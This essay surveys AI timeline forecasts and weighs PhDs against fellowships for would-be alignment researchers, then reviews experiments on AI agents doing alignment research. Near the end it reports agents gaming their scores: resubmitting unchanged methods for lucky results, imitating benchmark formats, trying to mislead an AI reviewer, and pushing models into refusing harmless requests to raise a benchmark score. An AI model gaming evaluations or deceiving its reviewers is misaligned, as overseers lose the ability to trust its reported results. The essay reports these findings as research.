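In the autumn of 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Patel changed position mainly because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics and evidence that it was already speeding up AI development. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, because a developer can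 try many ideas and see which ones work. That argument applies less well to alignment research with no clear measure of success. Patel kept the 2030 forecast when answering critics of the essay in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a slower transition. In a discussion with Kokotajlo published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress caused by AI improving AI. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly over whether better software alone can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of chips and data is roughly fixed. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not to happen soon, and Erdil doesn't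 think the evidence for it is strong enough.

In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Toby Ord gives a median date of 2038 for "transformative" AI. Ord defines this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. In a podcast recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away.

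Treating each of these dates as a median for the automation date, and counting from December 2026, gives very different break-even multipliers:

| Source of the date | Event | Date | M | PhD | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Late 2027 | About 1 year | 32 | 1.19 |
| OpenAI (a goal) | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | 1.3 years | 14 | 1.14 |
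| Patel | AI equal to the best human AI researchers | About 2028 | 2 years | 5.7 | 1.09 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 | 12 years | 1.3 | 1.01 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 14 years | 1.3 | 1.01 |

Many PhDs might make someone 1.3 times as productive, but almost none could make someone 32 times as productive. A good fellowship could plausibly meet every figure in the fellowship column.

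### How much the forecasts move

A PhD student relying on these dates would have had reason to reconsider several times in 2026. In January, the Irish Examiner reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecast for AI that can code autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s, and put superintelligence in 2034. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought it likely in 2027.

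The biggest reason for the November change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to three times would not have surprised it. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was responsible for a speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They published quickly, without having worked out why the model was wrong. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

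The August edition, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), explains that the group's forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. But the group is also calling for a pause or a slower pace. If governments or companies agreed to either, automation would come later and newly trained researchers would have more time to help. Someone deciding whether to train should therefore use a somewhat longer timeline than the published one. How much longer depends on how likely they think a slowdown is.

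Recent experience also gives a reason to use a shorter forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked predictions against what happened over 18 months and found that nearly everyone, including Todd, had expected slower progress. AI company leaders were the main exception, and were only slightly too optimistic. That is a good reason to take early dates seriously, although 18 months is a short record. Mowshowitz welcomed the shorter forecasts but still thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was a little less likely than not, and worried that some people were overreacting.

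### Planning on the whole distribution

A single median leaves out much of this uncertainty. Ord argues that people should have "broad" timelines, with a substantial chance of AI arriving soon and a substantial chance of it taking decades. Well-informed experts disagree, so a narrow forecast would give some of them very little chance of being right. Many of the experts are also very uncertain. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top human experts at almost everything was 2030, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. He gave a 28% chance of it arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability. Ord's own 80% range is from three years to 100.

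The shape of the forecast makes a large difference to the return on a PhD. Imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that the right median is one year, as Kokotajlo's recent remarks imply, or 12 years, as Ord thinks. Their overall median is about 2.8 years, and putting that into the basic formula gives a break-even multiplier of 3.5. But the right method is to average the expected output across both cases:

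without training: (1.4 + 17.3) / 2 = 9.4 useful years

with a PhD: k × (0.05 + 13.0) / 2 = 6.5 × k

The two are equal when k is about 1.4. This value is so much lower because the slow case contains most of the years in which anyone could do useful research. In the fast case, the PhD student loses nearly all of the expected work, but that is less than a year and a half.

Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. This estimate depends heavily on his timeline. If transformative AI had a constant chance of arriving each year, the book would keep 42% of its value with a median arrival time of four years, and 3% with a median of one year. Ord had earlier wondered whether AGI was too close to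 justify writing *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks, and now considers it one of the best things he has done.

Ord also guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain their best option about half the time after they account for timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord's examples of slow options include completing a PhD, founding a field and training promising students in AI safety. The guess isn't based on data, but it's consistent with the break-even figures for Ord's median. Before any adjustment for growth in the field, a five-year delay requires a multiplier of 1.3 and a ten-year delay requires 1.8. With a four-year median, the requirements rise to 2.4 and 5.7, so fewer slow options would remain the best choice. Ord also thinks neglectedness sometimes matters more than the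 risk of finishing too late.

Long timelines could also make some training less useful. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, Ord expects the leading companies, the main technologies and the politics of AI to have changed a great deal. Skills tied to today's models may then be of little use, which favors teaching skills that apply to many kinds of system.

### The case for giving early dates extra weight

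The average above gives a useful year the same weight whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2045. Equal weighting is hard to defend if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe because, as Cotton-Barratt argued, an extra person can matter more when AI arrives early.

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt's median estimates implied that work on the early case was worth 15 times as much as work on the later one, ignoring how likely each case was. Those estimates covered much longer periods than today's forecasts. Still, if a year in the fast case above is worth 15 years in the slow case, the break-even multiplier rises from 1.4 to about 2.9 for the PhD and from 1.03 to 1.1 for a fellowship.

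The top comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* accepts much of Ord's argument but recommends that most people focus on short timelines anyway. The commenter gave full automation of AI research and development a 25% chance of arriving within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Besides citing neglectedness, the commenter argued that a world that still looks like today's is easier to plan for, and that early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce. The commenter added that work aimed at short timelines tends to remain useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon.

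The last of these reasons applies only partly to training. A three-month fellowship is useful in both cases, but a new employee who spends years on urgent projects may never learn what longer training would have taught them. Ord also thinks that professionals in the field already give early dates a lot of extra weight, perhaps too much, while governments and the rest of society do too little to prepare for them.

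Giving more weight to early dates doesn't necessarily mean doing more alignment research. One commenter on Ord's essay argued that the sooner AI arrives, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time, and that this makes efforts to delay AI more attractive. Someone persuaded by this might skip a PhD to work on policy.

The commenter on Lawsen's post who raised the growth of the field suggested a way for a whole community to divide its effort. If AI were equally likely to arrive within ten years, in the medium term or much later, perhaps 70% of the work should go to the first case and 15% to each of the others. Some people would still spend years building skills, but fewer than the probabilities alone suggest. One person can't divide a career like that but can change course, and Lawsen pointed out that it's easier to drop out of a PhD than to get into one. A student who sees automation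 coming can leave early and use what they have learned. But if the first clear sign is the arrival of AGI, it will be too late to switch. Someone who started work straight away can still respond if forecasts lengthen. Lawsen wasn't sure which choice this favors overall.

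## Should someone still start a PhD?

A PhD is the longest training on the usual route into alignment research, so early automation threatens it most. Someone who applies to American programmes this December will usually start in autumn 2027 and finish in 2032 or 2033. By then, if Kokotajlo is right, AI will have been able to do all AI research for more than four years, whereas on Ord's view transformative AI will probably still be some way off.

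### A median is not a deadline

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, Lawsen warns against reading a median forecast as the date when something will happen. In early 2023, the Metaculus median for AGI was July 2027, but the same forecasters gave only a 7% chance of AGI arriving during 2027 and an 11% chance that it would not arrive before 2050. Anyone who took July 2027 as a deadline would have ruled out starting a PhD in autumn 2023, yet a student who started then would now be in the fourth year.

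Lawsen also thinks a PhD is closer to an entry-level research job than to more years of school, and mentions a paper that Collin Burns wrote by the second year of a PhD. But the first year or two of an American PhD can be mostly classes, and if automation comes early, those may be the only years the student gets. Some jobs also require the degree, so skipping it doesn't always lead to the same career sooner.

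80,000 Hours' guide *AI safety technical research* agrees that choosing a path that suits someone probably adds more to their impact than the delay takes away. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the guide refers readers to Lawsen's post and Lawsen was an adviser at 80,000 Hours.

Lawsen's post also gives reasons for caution. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from something like today's leading models, which are harder to work on at a university than in a company. Some students never get to work on anything relevant to alignment. Many jobs don't require a PhD, so it looks like a mistake to start one before finding out whether such a job is available.

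### What readers objected to

The reader who wanted a higher standard of personal fit thought the field should estimate how many of its members should be doing PhDs. As timelines shorten, that number should fall. Lawsen doubted that it is sensible to allocate a community's talent centrally, but admitted to not having argued the point. But the reader's objection doesn't really depend on central planning. If each applicant requires a better supervisor and a more relevant topic than they would have in 2020, fewer people will start PhDs even if nobody sets a number.

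The commenter who thought the field's growth makes early work more valuable also raised what Ord calls serial depth, the idea that a hundred people working for one year achieve far less than ten people working for ten years. This counts heavily against a PhD on an unrelated topic, which gives alignment researchers nothing to build on, but much less against a PhD on alignment, because later researchers build on the student's papers.

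Lawsen noted that a PhD is easier to leave than to enter. But a student can't respond to AI that has already arrived, and work experience can strengthen a later application. 80,000 Hours thinks many applicants will need a year or two as a research assistant to get the publications and references that good programmes expect. Someone who takes a research job first may therefore give up less than Lawsen's remark suggests, as long as they can still accept a student's income afterwards.

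### What a PhD is supposed to teach

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, recommends the degree for people who want to become research leads. A research lead comes up with ideas, picks the best ones and decides what to do when results come in. The opinions are mainly Adam Gleave's. He did a PhD at Berkeley and founded FAR.AI, an alignment research nonprofit.

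Gleave's argument for a PhD is mostly about feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell at once how promising it is. A student who brings a new idea every week therefore gets feedback weekly instead of twice a year. By learning to predict what several good researchers will say, and why, the student gradually develops independent judgement. Guaranteed funding for three to five years also leaves time to try two or more risky research agendas.

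The alternatives usually lack one of these ingredients. Independent researchers have the freedom but often no mentor, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Research engineers at companies learn to run experiments faster than PhD students do, but they mostly work on other people's ideas.

Gleave and colleagues estimate that becoming a research lead takes about five years. They call that path unattractive for someone who expects transformative AI within five years, and much better for someone who expects it in ten, because five years would be left to contribute. Subtracting like this treats the forecast as a deadline again. If ten years is only the median, and the chance of arrival is the same every year, the student has a 29% chance of finishing too late but can still expect about ten useful years after the PhD, because AI might take far longer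 than ten years to arrive. Someone who starts work immediately can expect about 14. With a five-year median, the expected working time is 3.6 years after a PhD and 7.2 years without one, so the PhD halves it, whereas subtraction would leave none.

It is harder to tell how much of a research lead's ability comes from the PhD. 80,000 Hours reports that the vast majority of research leads have one, but good programmes select people who are already promising researchers, and today's leads trained when there were fewer other ways into the field. Gleave also concedes a large gap in the training, which teaches people to predict whether a project will work but does little to teach them to judge whether the result would matter for safety. To learn this, students need supervisors or colleagues who care about the question.

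### The case from someone who left

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who started a technical AI safety PhD in Germany and quit. They found that academics had too little computing power for much of the research on frontier models, and no access to the inner workings of the most advanced ones. Academics also struggled to tell which problems were urgent because, unlike researchers inside a company, they didn't hear about safety failures as they happened. They may spend years on a problem that turns out not to matter to anyone who builds AI.

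The author also disputes that a PhD provides good feedback. Students may meet their supervisor only once a week, the supervisor may not be an expert in their area, and peer review comes long after the work is finished. This contradicts Gleave less than it seems, because Gleave is describing a student with an excellent supervisor in a strong department. Both say the mentor's quality matters enormously.

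The author called the shortage of computing power a medium-sized problem. Academics can often test an idea on a small model, but somebody with a larger budget then has to like the result enough to try it at scale. The shortage is less of a problem for interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), benchmarks and attempts to make models misbehave. Even so, the author regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power.

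*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* also gives good reasons to do one. Students build research taste by having the freedom to try ideas, watch them fail and come up with better ones. PhD places can also be easier to get than safety jobs. They may add more people to the field too, because a safety organisation that turns down one applicant will hire another who cares about safety, while a university department might otherwise have given the place to someone with no interest in safety.

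A commenter argued more bluntly that people who want to do research should do a PhD if they can get into one, because it is the easiest way for anyone without the degree to get research funding. They can also attend fellowships and training events during the PhD.

### Leaving before the end

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has no PhD. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he said that people are wrong to assume they have to finish one. He sees a PhD as a place to gain skills, and thinks it has already served its purpose if a student is offered a better research job. Nanda persuaded Josh Engels to leave an interpretability PhD a few years early and join his team, and admitted that he is biased about whether that was the right decision. He also said that students can often easily take a year's leave of absence, which lets them try a job without giving up their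 place.

Nanda agrees with Gleave on the main benefit. He thinks the field needs more people who can set new research agendas, and that PhDs are often better than industry jobs for learning this, because students can work on what they like. Gleave finished a PhD, Nanda never started one, and *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* was written by someone who quit, yet all three say that the freedom of a PhD helps people learn to choose questions. Their agreement is more convincing than any one of their recommendations, because each had a reason to defend a different path.

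People in the field have been leaving PhDs early for years. Three of the researchers interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* had dropped out of PhDs, while almost all the others had finished one or were still studying. The interviews were with people who succeeded, so they can't show how often dropping out goes badly. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* says a PhD is sometimes worth starting but not finishing, and advises students to accept a chance to do research at a lab.

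The option to leave is only useful to someone who will take it. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* says that its author had planned, before enrolling, to reassess later, and that this made it easier to leave. Others stay because quitting feels like failure. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post from late 2024, warns that leaving may also upset a supervisor and make things harder for the safety community. A job offer is probably a better reason to leave than a new forecast, which may be revised and doesn't give the student somewhere to go. The AI Futures Project's dates moved both earlier and later during 2026.

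### What advisers say now

80,000 Hours' guide still says timelines shouldn't affect the decision much, but parts of it are old. It gives a 2022 estimate of around 300 technical researchers and describes hugely transformative AI as plausible by the end of the 2030s.

The organisation's co-founder, Benjamin Todd, has given more recent advice. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast episode from May 2026, Todd described three scenarios. They affect a student who starts in autumn 2027 very differently:

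| Todd's scenario | What happens | A PhD from 2027 to 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI companies automate AI research within one to four years | The student is still in the programme |
| Medium | Automation comes in the early 2030s, and very powerful AI by the end of the decade | The student graduates around the time it matters most |
| Plateau | Progress stalls until a new method or much more computing power arrives | The student has a long career |

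Todd recommends planning over at least five to ten years, because the years just after AGI may also offer important work. As timelines shorten, people should give less weight to building skills, but not ignore it. As a simple test, he estimates that a year of training that raises someone's productivity by 20% makes up for the time spent after roughly four or five years. This is slightly optimistic if the trainee does nothing useful during that year, since recovering the lost work would take five more years, or six in total. A five-year PhD with no useful output would have to double a person's productivity to make up for the lost work within ten years of starting.

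In another interview that month, Qureshi (2026) discussed with Todd how people can move into AI safety within months through courses, networking, a portfolio project and fellowships. Neither conversation rules out a PhD, but this advice focuses on much shorter training, a change of emphasis from a guide that calls a PhD practically the default for research leads.

### Which parts keep their value?

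PhD students have traditionally spent much of their time writing code, running experiments and writing up the results. The agents in the sycophancy experiment already did much of this work for a few dollars an hour. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that language models were good at junior-level work in many fields but bad at expert work, and models have improved a lot since then. A student who mainly wants to become a faster programmer should not need a five-year PhD.

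Choosing questions probably keeps its value for longer. *How to do a PhD in AI safety*, a guide by a PhD student, says much of the challenge of research is asking the right question. It advises students to write a personal research agenda that explains how the work could reduce the risk from AI, how it relates to what others are doing and where each project fits. A student with access to cheap AI labor could test many more ideas from such an agenda, but could also produce many papers without learning to tell which ones matter.

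When several parts of a project could fail, the guide recommends starting with the part that will be most informative for the time it takes. Someone who supervises AI agents faces a similar choice, because a mistaken assumption can spoil every experiment that follows. Todd expects messy judgement calls to become more valuable as AI automates the work around them, and gives the example of engineers who review AI-written code. The value of this judgement depends on AI taking longer to learn to choose questions and judge results than to run experiments.

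The credential may also keep its value. A professor needs a PhD, and *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* says government agencies care about degrees much more than small start-ups do. A reply to *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development* suggests that a college degree may become a stronger signal as AI improves, because AI will help everyone do better on work tests and make applicants harder to tell apart. The same could apply to a doctorate. But becoming a professor usually takes several more years after the PhD, so this benefit matters mostly if AI arrives late.

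AI also makes learning faster. If language models help a student reach the frontier of a field in one year instead of two, the student may be ready to leave sooner, even if the university doesn't shorten the degree.

### Three people

A final-year undergraduate should apply for PhDs, fellowships and jobs at the same time. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* estimates that applications take between a few days and a few weeks and cost around $80 per programme. The student can turn down an offer, and has most of a year to learn more before a PhD would start in autumn. A PhD is a good choice if the supervisor has time and knows about safety, and the student can choose the topic. A research job with an equally good mentor would be better, unless the student wants to become a professor.

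Timelines should change the advice when the PhD on offer is mediocre. If the median timeline is two years, the student should look for a fellowship or a job instead. With a median of 12 years, even a PhD in general machine learning could be worthwhile if it teaches research well. An undergraduate with years left before graduating should normally finish the degree first. The reply about college degrees strongly discourages dropping out without an excellent alternative.

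A third-year PhD student has done most of the classes and is reaching the part that Gleave values most. Gleave advises students to work mainly on their own ideas after the first year or two. If the topic is relevant to alignment and the work is going well, the student should usually stay until a better research job comes up, then take leave to try it if possible. If the topic is irrelevant and the supervisor won't let the student change it, the time already spent is no reason to continue.

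Forecasts of when research will be automated matter to this student mainly if they could do much more useful work elsewhere. Suppose they have two years of the PhD left and get half as much useful research done in that time as they would in a job. For finishing to be worthwhile, it must then make them 1.5 times as productive afterwards if the median forecast is two years from now, but only 1.06 times if it is 12.

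An *experienced machine-learning engineer* has the weakest reason to start a PhD. 80,000 Hours says strong software engineers can apply immediately for jobs in empirical safety research, and a PhD would bring a large pay cut while teaching some skills they already have. The engineer can also help right away if AI comes soon. They may lack practice in choosing what to study, but a job at a large lab could provide it, since some of these labs no longer separate research leads sharply from the people who carry out the work.

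If the engineer spends a year or two on other people's ideas with no prospect of proposing their own, a PhD would then make sense, given a long timeline and a good supervisor. Gleave thinks people who start later with more experience can work independently sooner. If the timeline is short, changing teams would be better. Staying put becomes riskier as AI takes over more of the coding, because coding skill, which got the engineer the job, is among the first skills to lose value.

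## How much alignment research can AI do without expert guidance?

AI agents can now reduce some well-understood alignment failures in small models more effectively than methods that experienced researchers designed but could not test. Giving the agents those researchers' ideas to start from did not improve the results. Both findings come from Chen and colleagues, who ran ten experiments, including one on sycophancy. This matters for training human researchers because those who designed the methods had spent an average of two and a half years in AI safety, longer than any fellowship.

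### The ten failures

| Failure | What the model does wrong | What the hidden test used |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback in a new set of conversations |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick | A different family of tricks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Agents that use tools |
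| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Different games |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | Different incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Stories about two people, with new occupations |
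| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | European privacy rules |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | Text adventures that reward unethical choices |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

For every failure, five agents followed the same cycle as in the sycophancy experiment. They first read a literature survey that four other AI agents had written. They knew the names of three to five benchmarks and the model's starting score on each, but never saw the test questions. The agents could use almost any training technique, but they could not take training data from themselves or from a larger model, because a method could then succeed just by copying a better-behaved system.

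For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden test. On the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve, the best method closed 82% of the gap for deception but only 26% for sycophancy. The methods also worked when Chen and colleagues applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

A further check used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. An AI judge then rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison. The score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. The benchmarks had shown a much larger improvement in honesty.

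The audits also suggest that extra AI labor of this kind brings diminishing returns. For deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner. For prompt injection, the middle method gained 6.2 points and the winner gained 6.6. This evidence comes from only four methods for each of two failures, but it is relevant to funders who hope to buy a lot of this labor later.

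### Do experienced researchers' ideas help?

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each researcher chose the failure they felt most confident about and had up to eight hours per idea to write a proposal. Each proposal had to specify what to train the model on, where the data would come from and how to build it. The researchers could use AI to find papers and help with the writing, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert then reviewed each proposal. This process produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures.

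The research team implemented every idea, trained the model three times and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long costs about $128, excluding processors, which is roughly a tenth of the cost of one person's full eight hours.

This comparison was very uneven because the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best one, while the researchers never saw their ideas run. For three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the check on general abilities with a score above zero. But an idea scores zero if it fails on a single benchmark, and a researcher who had seen that happen could have tried to fix it. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest either, and propose that people choose the tests, agents search for methods,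 and people refine the most promising ones.

In the more informative experiment, the agents in each of 30 new runs received one human researcher's full proposal and were told to implement it faithfully, measure it and then improve it. They could combine it with other techniques, or drop it if something else clearly worked better after a fair trial. In another 30 runs, on the same seven failures and the same models, the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached about the same performance.

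Chen and colleagues tested whether teams working on jailbreaks would benefit from starting with several human ideas rather than one. They compared three kinds of team, running each kind seven times. Some teams had no human idea, some shared one, and in others each of the five agents began with a different one. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, although the difference could easily be chance. Starting with five ideas made the methods more varied, but only for about the first 20 attempts. After that, all the teams settled on one family of methods.

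One likely explanation is that the people and the agents had similar ideas. For deception, the best human proposal and the agents' best method both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as when asked plainly. AI judges also rated the human ideas no more novel than the agents' winning methods, with scores out of 100 of 36 versus 39 for sycophancy and 41 versus 42 for power seeking. When Chen and colleagues made the agents discard proposals that a judge found predictable, the winning methods' novelty scores rose to 64 for sycophancy and 66 for power seeking. In the Petri audit, the more novel method did much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

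The experiment does not show that the agents could do without any human ideas, because every run started from the same survey of published research, most of it presumably written by people. Chen and colleagues compared a person's choice of starting direction with the agents' own choice. They did not test a mentor who looks at the results after a day and suggests what to try next, which is much closer to what a supervisor does. The 28 participants also may not represent the best alignment researchers, and people at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

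Even with those limits, the result is discouraging for anyone who wants to train mainly to propose fixes for failures that already have good benchmarks. A few years of experience gave people no visible advantage in telling the agents where to start.

### People's guidance was in the tests

The agents depended on people to decide what to measure. Before accepting a benchmark, the research team read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the labels were correct and that the model was showing the failure rather than misunderstanding the test.

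When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and lost 12% on the other. Three more teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, also made large gains, but almost none of these carried over to other tests. Some of their methods worked by making the model refuse more requests. These methods failed a separate check, and in the worst case the model complied with only about 6% of harmless requests.

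The same thing happened on a larger scale when 12 agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, and another 12 did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. Petri scored all ten failures, most of which, such as self-harm and harassment, were not in the main experiment. The average audit score improved from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger one. But the highest-scoring attempts produced models that refused too many harmless requests. On the smaller model, the best attempt that passed every check scored 22, while the best one rejected for refusing too much scored 48. The experiment's designers had expected this and added the check in advance. Without it, the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with a much better score.

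The check on general abilities was weaker. In the main experiment, all ten reported methods made the model worse at following instructions, and for five failures the loss was between 9.5 and 12 percentage points. The methods still passed because the tests were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Someone has to notice a limit like this and decide whether it is acceptable.

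Chen and colleagues also tested, on a small scale, the plan to have one generation of AI align the next. They had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet could only create training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best needed only around 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet was also optimizing the same audit score used to judge its success, so the result covers only the ten failures in the audit.

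New or rare failures may have no benchmark, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents then have nothing to improve against. Some failures may also appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, so testing each fix could take far longer than the half-hour training runs in this study. Alignment could then progress more slowly than capabilities.

These experiments cover only part of a researcher's job, which also includes choosing a problem, designing and running experiments, interpreting the results and, in alignment, deciding whether a system is safe. AI is much better at some of these tasks than others.

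### Running experiments

Agents have made the most measurable progress on practical work. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (2026) examined the tasks its researchers gave to agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

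Success rates vary widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, which runs a model once it has been trained. Researchers could already hand over most of the work of monitoring training runs, but not most complex work on inference code.

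Part of the overall improvement may come from people learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed between March and October. The figures also cover OpenAI's research in general, not alignment in particular. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), which has the same main title, used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Applied to alignment research, the same method might leave out much of the hardest work.

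The September report also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI said at the time that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Researchers at the company already value this help highly. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. This suggests that agents could substitute for a large part of a team. The survey doesn't measure what they would be worth with nobody left to direct them, because the question was about losing only some of the staff.

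Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Its estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings and can't be compared directly with OpenAI's success rates.

### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI chooses good experiments, separately from whether it can write the code. It includes eight research tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI model under test describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports the result, and the model then decides what to try next. Every run uses the same coding agent and ends after 40 hours of computing on one processor or 120 hours in total.

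For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent. At least two attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing each side needed:

compute multiplier = computing time the best expert needed / computing time the model needed to reach the same score

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's, so if the expert needed 30 hours and the model needed 10, it would be 3. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

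Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency multiplier for choosing experiments has doubled about every three months, with an uncertainty interval of 1.7 to 5 months. Before that, it took 14 months to double. A fellowship lasts about three months, so if the trend continues, AI could become twice as efficient at choosing experiments during a single fellowship.

Models are quickly getting better at reaching a good solution with little compute, but the quality of their best solutions has improved much more slowly. Measured against the best expert's score, that quality has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up. If alignment mainly needs better methods, the slower trend may matter more.

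A clear score also seemed to help the models. In another version of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a hidden test existed but withheld the scoring rule and the data normally used to check progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the human experts had not worked under these conditions, and with only four tasks the fall was not statistically significant. The models usually built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while the older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the final score poorly. AI can therefore attempt to design a useful test, and newer models seem to be better at it. A wrong guess matters more in alignment, where there may be no hidden score to reveal the mistake.

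None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Of the human submissions, 72% combined known components, 20% only tuned a known method and 8% changed a component substantially. People were no more inventive than the models on these tasks, although 40 hours of computing may not leave much room for invention.

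*TasteVal* did not allow the experts to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. It therefore shows that AI can outperform people working without it, but not whether a person working with Opus 5.5 would do better than Opus 5.5 alone, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to train. Chen and colleagues did test combining people's ideas with AI and found no benefit, but they only tested ideas given at the start.

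### Interpreting results

Two runs of the same training method rarely give exactly the same score, so a method can look better by luck. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

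Some of the agents that worked on alignment failures tried to exploit the variation instead. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the AI reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. An AI monitor caught these cases, and undetected errors are a separate concern.

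AI is getting better at predicting results before an experiment runs. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments. Recent models removed about half of the avoidable error in a baseline that guesses the previous score will repeat. If the trend continues, models would remove 90% of that error by October 2030. AI is improving much more slowly at predicting results than at choosing experiments.

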